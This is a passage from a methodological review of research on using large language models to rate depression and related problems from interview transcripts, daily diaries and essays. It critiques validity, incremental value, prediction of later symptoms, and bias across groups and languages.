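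Lin also found, more suggestively, that among participants below the PHQ-8 cut-off, those with more trauma symptoms were flagged by more configurations than their PHQ-8 totals predicted (partial correlations of 0.36 in the first set of interviews and 0.23 in the second). The models may have counted distress about trauma as depression, an easy mistake because the interviewer asks about both. But a single PHQ-8 total contains error, and someone with many trauma symptoms may be more depressed than that total shows, in which case the models would have been partly right.

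The link with talkativeness is harder to explain away. Participants who spoke more were also flagged by more configurations than their PHQ-8 totals predicted, with partial correlations of 0.25 and 0.26. A longer transcript contains more remarks that a model might count as symptoms. A model that flags people more readily when they talk more would underrate depression in people who give short answers.

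Li and colleagues compared their models' scores from the structured depression interview and from the life history with 19 other measures. Both sets of scores correlated moderately to strongly with anxiety, post-traumatic stress and general distress. The structured interview scores were somewhat more closely related to drug problems, and the life history scores to extraversion and conscientiousness. With only about 105 students, these differences could be due to chance.

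Li and colleagues count negative correlations with life satisfaction and emotional stability as evidence of discriminant validity. But anxious people also tend to be dissatisfied and emotionally unstable, so any measure of distress should correlate negatively with both traits. A clearly lower correlation with anxiety than with depression would be more useful evidence.

### Ratings of other kinds of problem

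Models seem better at separating broad kinds of psychological problem. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) asked 108 adults to record a video of about a minute each day about that day's most significant event. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, read the transcripts and rated five kinds of problem: negative emotion, withdrawal from others, impulsiveness, hostility and excessive self-control. The researchers averaged the six models' ratings.

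Each rating agreed best with the participants' own daily reports of the same kind of problem. For people's overall levels, these correlations averaged 0.42 and were highest for negative emotion, at 0.61. If the models had detected only general distress, these correlations should not have been higher than those between different kinds of problem.

The separation was less clear against other measures. When Ringwald and colleagues used questionnaires from the start of the study, the matching correlations averaged only 0.28, and several ratings correlated most strongly with a different kind of problem. The models' ratings of impulsiveness correlated at 0.32 with interviewers' ratings of impulsiveness but at 0.50 with interviewers' ratings of negative emotion. Ringwald and colleagues point out that the participants' daily self-reports often didn't match the other measures either, so those measures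 may be partly responsible.

None of this shows that the models can separate depression from anxiety. Negative emotion covers both, and the interview measure that agreed with it best (0.60) added together symptoms of depression, generalised anxiety, social anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder.

### Differences between people and between days

A doctor who screens new patients wants to know which of them are depressed. A doctor who follows one patient wants to know whether she is worse than last week. A score can answer one question well and the other badly, as in this invented example, where two people rate their own depression from 0 to 10 on three days and a model rates their diaries:

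| | Own ratings | Average | Model's ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 5, 4, 3 | 4 |
| Dev | 7, 8, 9 | 8 | 10, 9, 8 | 9 |

The between-person correlation compares people's averages. The two sets of averages agree here, since the model correctly puts Dev above Carla. The within-person correlation compares each day with the same person's average. It is −1 here, since both people get worse over the three days while the model's ratings show them improving.

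*Large language models for depression assessment from brief daily diaries* reports both correlations for depression, apparently from the same 108 people as Ringwald and colleagues' study. Participants kept diaries for 14 to 21 days and rated their depression each day.

| Comparison with the models' ratings | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated depression, within people across days | 0.45 | 0.40–0.49 |
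| Self-rated depression, between people's averages | 0.61 | 0.43–0.75 |
| Depression severity in a clinical interview | 0.53 | 0.35–0.68 |

These are good results for a minute of speech about the day's main event, particularly because the clinical interview was a separate conversation.

The within-person correlation also removes stable differences in how much people talk and how openly they describe their feelings, because it compares each person only with themselves.

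Still, with a correlation of 0.45, the typical error is almost 90% as large as it would be if we assumed every day was average for that person. This helps reconcile the result with Emden and colleagues' study of weekly voice diaries, where models trained for each person could barely detect when someone had become worse. A score can follow daily ups and downs on average but still be too noisy to identify a particular bad day reliably.

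### What the score adds to self-report

If a person has already filled in a questionnaire, a language score is useful only if it adds information to the questionnaire. Researchers test this incremental validity by predicting an outcome from the questionnaire alone, then checking whether adding the language score improves the prediction. Plank and colleagues describe the reverse test, adding the questionnaire to the language score, which would show what the questionnaire contributes.

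In *Large language models for depression assessment from brief daily diaries*, the models' ratings helped predict depression severity in the clinical interview even after the researchers controlled for self-report. The partial beta was 0.33, so among people with the same self-reported depression, those whose diary ratings were one standard deviation higher had interview scores 0.33 standard deviations higher on average.

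If the regression contained only these two predictors, the published figures imply that self-report alone also correlated at about 0.53 with the interview. Self-report would explain about 28% of the variance in interview scores, and the two predictors together would explain about 35%. That gain is worthwhile, but the confidence interval for the partial beta runs from 0.07 to 0.58, so the true gain could be close to zero.

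The gain also doesn't prove that the diaries contained anything that self-report had missed. Every measure has random error, so two measures of the same thing usually predict better together than either does alone. A second questionnaire might have helped just as much, so researchers would have to add one first and then see whether the diaries still improved the prediction.

A score can easily seem to add information, as in Gu and colleagues' results on sick leave and healthcare visits. They report that scores from the depression essay predicted these outcomes at least as well as the questionnaires in 9 of 12 comparisons, but six of the nine involved the anxiety and worry questionnaires. For example, a score trained to predict the worry questionnaire correlated at 0.29 with healthcare visits, compared with 0.11 for the questionnaire itself.

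However, that score came from an essay about depression. Scores for depression and anxiety from the same text are nearly identical, so the score probably worked because it measured depression, which was more closely related to healthcare visits than worry was. The essay scores did at least as well as the two depression questionnaires in only three of six comparisons, and no difference was larger than 0.05.

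### People who have trouble describing their feelings

A model might add the most information for people who can't report their symptoms accurately, such as those with alexithymia, who find it hard to recognise and describe their own emotions. Lam, Xian and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Deep learning for detecting depression in individuals with and without alexithymia*, a study of 299 Cantonese speakers, 194 of whom had a history of major depression. They trained eight older language models on transcripts of HAM-D interviews, then compared how well the models and a seven-item depression questionnaire identified people with a HAM-D score of 8 or more.

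The models' AUCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.89, compared with 0.79 for the questionnaire. Among the 50 people with alexithymia, the models' AUCs were 0.79 to 0.96, while the questionnaire's was 0.35. An AUC below 0.50 means the people the clinician considered depressed tended to report less depression than the others.

Lam and colleagues conclude that language models could improve detection of depression in people with alexithymia. But the models read the same interview that was used to establish the criterion, while the questionnaire was a separate measure. This criterion contamination strongly favoured the models.

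The 0.35 is also uncertain because only 15 of the 50 participants were not depressed according to the HAM-D. The researchers had identified alexithymia with another self-report questionnaire, so those 15 may have included many people who rate themselves negatively on any form. That would make the depression questionnaire look worse than it is. A fairer test would give the models different material, such as a life history or a diary, and compare both the models' scores and the questionnaire's with the clinician's rating.

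### Predicting later symptoms

A score would add more valuable information if it showed who was about to become more depressed. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* (Hur, Heffner and colleagues, 2024) tested this in groups of 179 and 288 adults, most in the United Kingdom. Participants filled in the PHQ-9 and answered nine neutrally worded open questions based on its items, such as how they had been sleeping. They filled in the PHQ-9 again three weeks later.

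Human raters and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, rated how positive and negative each answer was, and their ratings correlated at 0.96. People who had written more negatively tended to have higher PHQ-9 totals three weeks later than others with the same initial total. This held in both groups, whether humans or GPT-3.5 rated the answers. A program's counts of positive and negative words did not predict later totals after adjusting for the initial total.

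The effect was small. In the second group, predictions based on the human ratings had a typical error of 3.23 points. The standard deviation of the actual changes was 3.25 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would have been almost as accurate. The first group's result was better, with a typical error of 3.05 points against a standard deviation of 3.39, but those predictions also used the initial PHQ-9 total. People with unusually high totals tend to score lower the next time, which accounts for part of the better result.

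The essays may not have contained any information about the future. Even if nobody's depression changed in the three weeks and the two PHQ-9 totals differed only through random error, the essays would still improve the prediction of the second total, because they would help correct the error in the first. With the correlations that Hur and colleagues published, this alone could produce an effect at least as large as the one they found.

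The human ratings also correlated about as strongly with current depression as with later depression. Ignoring the minus signs, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.61 in the first group, and 0.58 and 0.60 in the second. A stronger test would measure depression several times at the start, to reduce the error in the initial score, and follow people long enough for many of them to really change. The participants' average totals moved by less than half a point in three weeks.

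### Groups and languages

Rai and colleagues found the gap between White and Black Facebook users (0.39 against 0.13) with an earlier, trained model. Most of the studies above are too small to show whether a large language model that only follows instructions has the same weakness. Researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large, but Li and colleagues' 110 students included only about 29 who identified as Black. Ringwald and colleagues say they could not test for bias in their sample, and warn that models may have learned social stereotypes about mental illness from their training text.

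Equal correlations across groups would not show that a score is fair, because the model could still score one group higher than another at the same PHQ-9 total. If its scores matched men's PHQ-9 totals but were 3 points above women's, a woman with a total of 7 would reach the cut-off of 10 and a man with the same total would not.

Offsets can also differ between languages, as they did when GPT-4o and Qwen3 rated Chinese and English versions of the same posts. Because the posts had the same content, that difference must come from the language or the translation. Most other comparisons between languages are much harder to interpret. Plank and colleagues' scores correlated with self-report at 0.43 to 0.69 for the English essays and 0.14 to 0.27 for the German patients' accounts. But the essay writers were answering a direct question about depression, while the patients described all kinds of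 problems, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of language.

Some of what a model learns seems to carry over to another language and kind of text. Plank and colleagues used a program that represents English and German texts in the same way, so they could train a regression in one language and test it in the other. Predictions from regressions trained on the English essays correlated at 0.14 to 0.19 with the German patients' depression scores, compared with 0.26 to 0.27 for regressions trained on other patients at the same clinic. In the opposite direction, the correlations were 0.31 to 0.34, about half of those for regressions trained on essays. The language and the kind of text changed together, so either could explain the lower correlations. Translating the German accounts into English and scoring both versions would separate the two effects.
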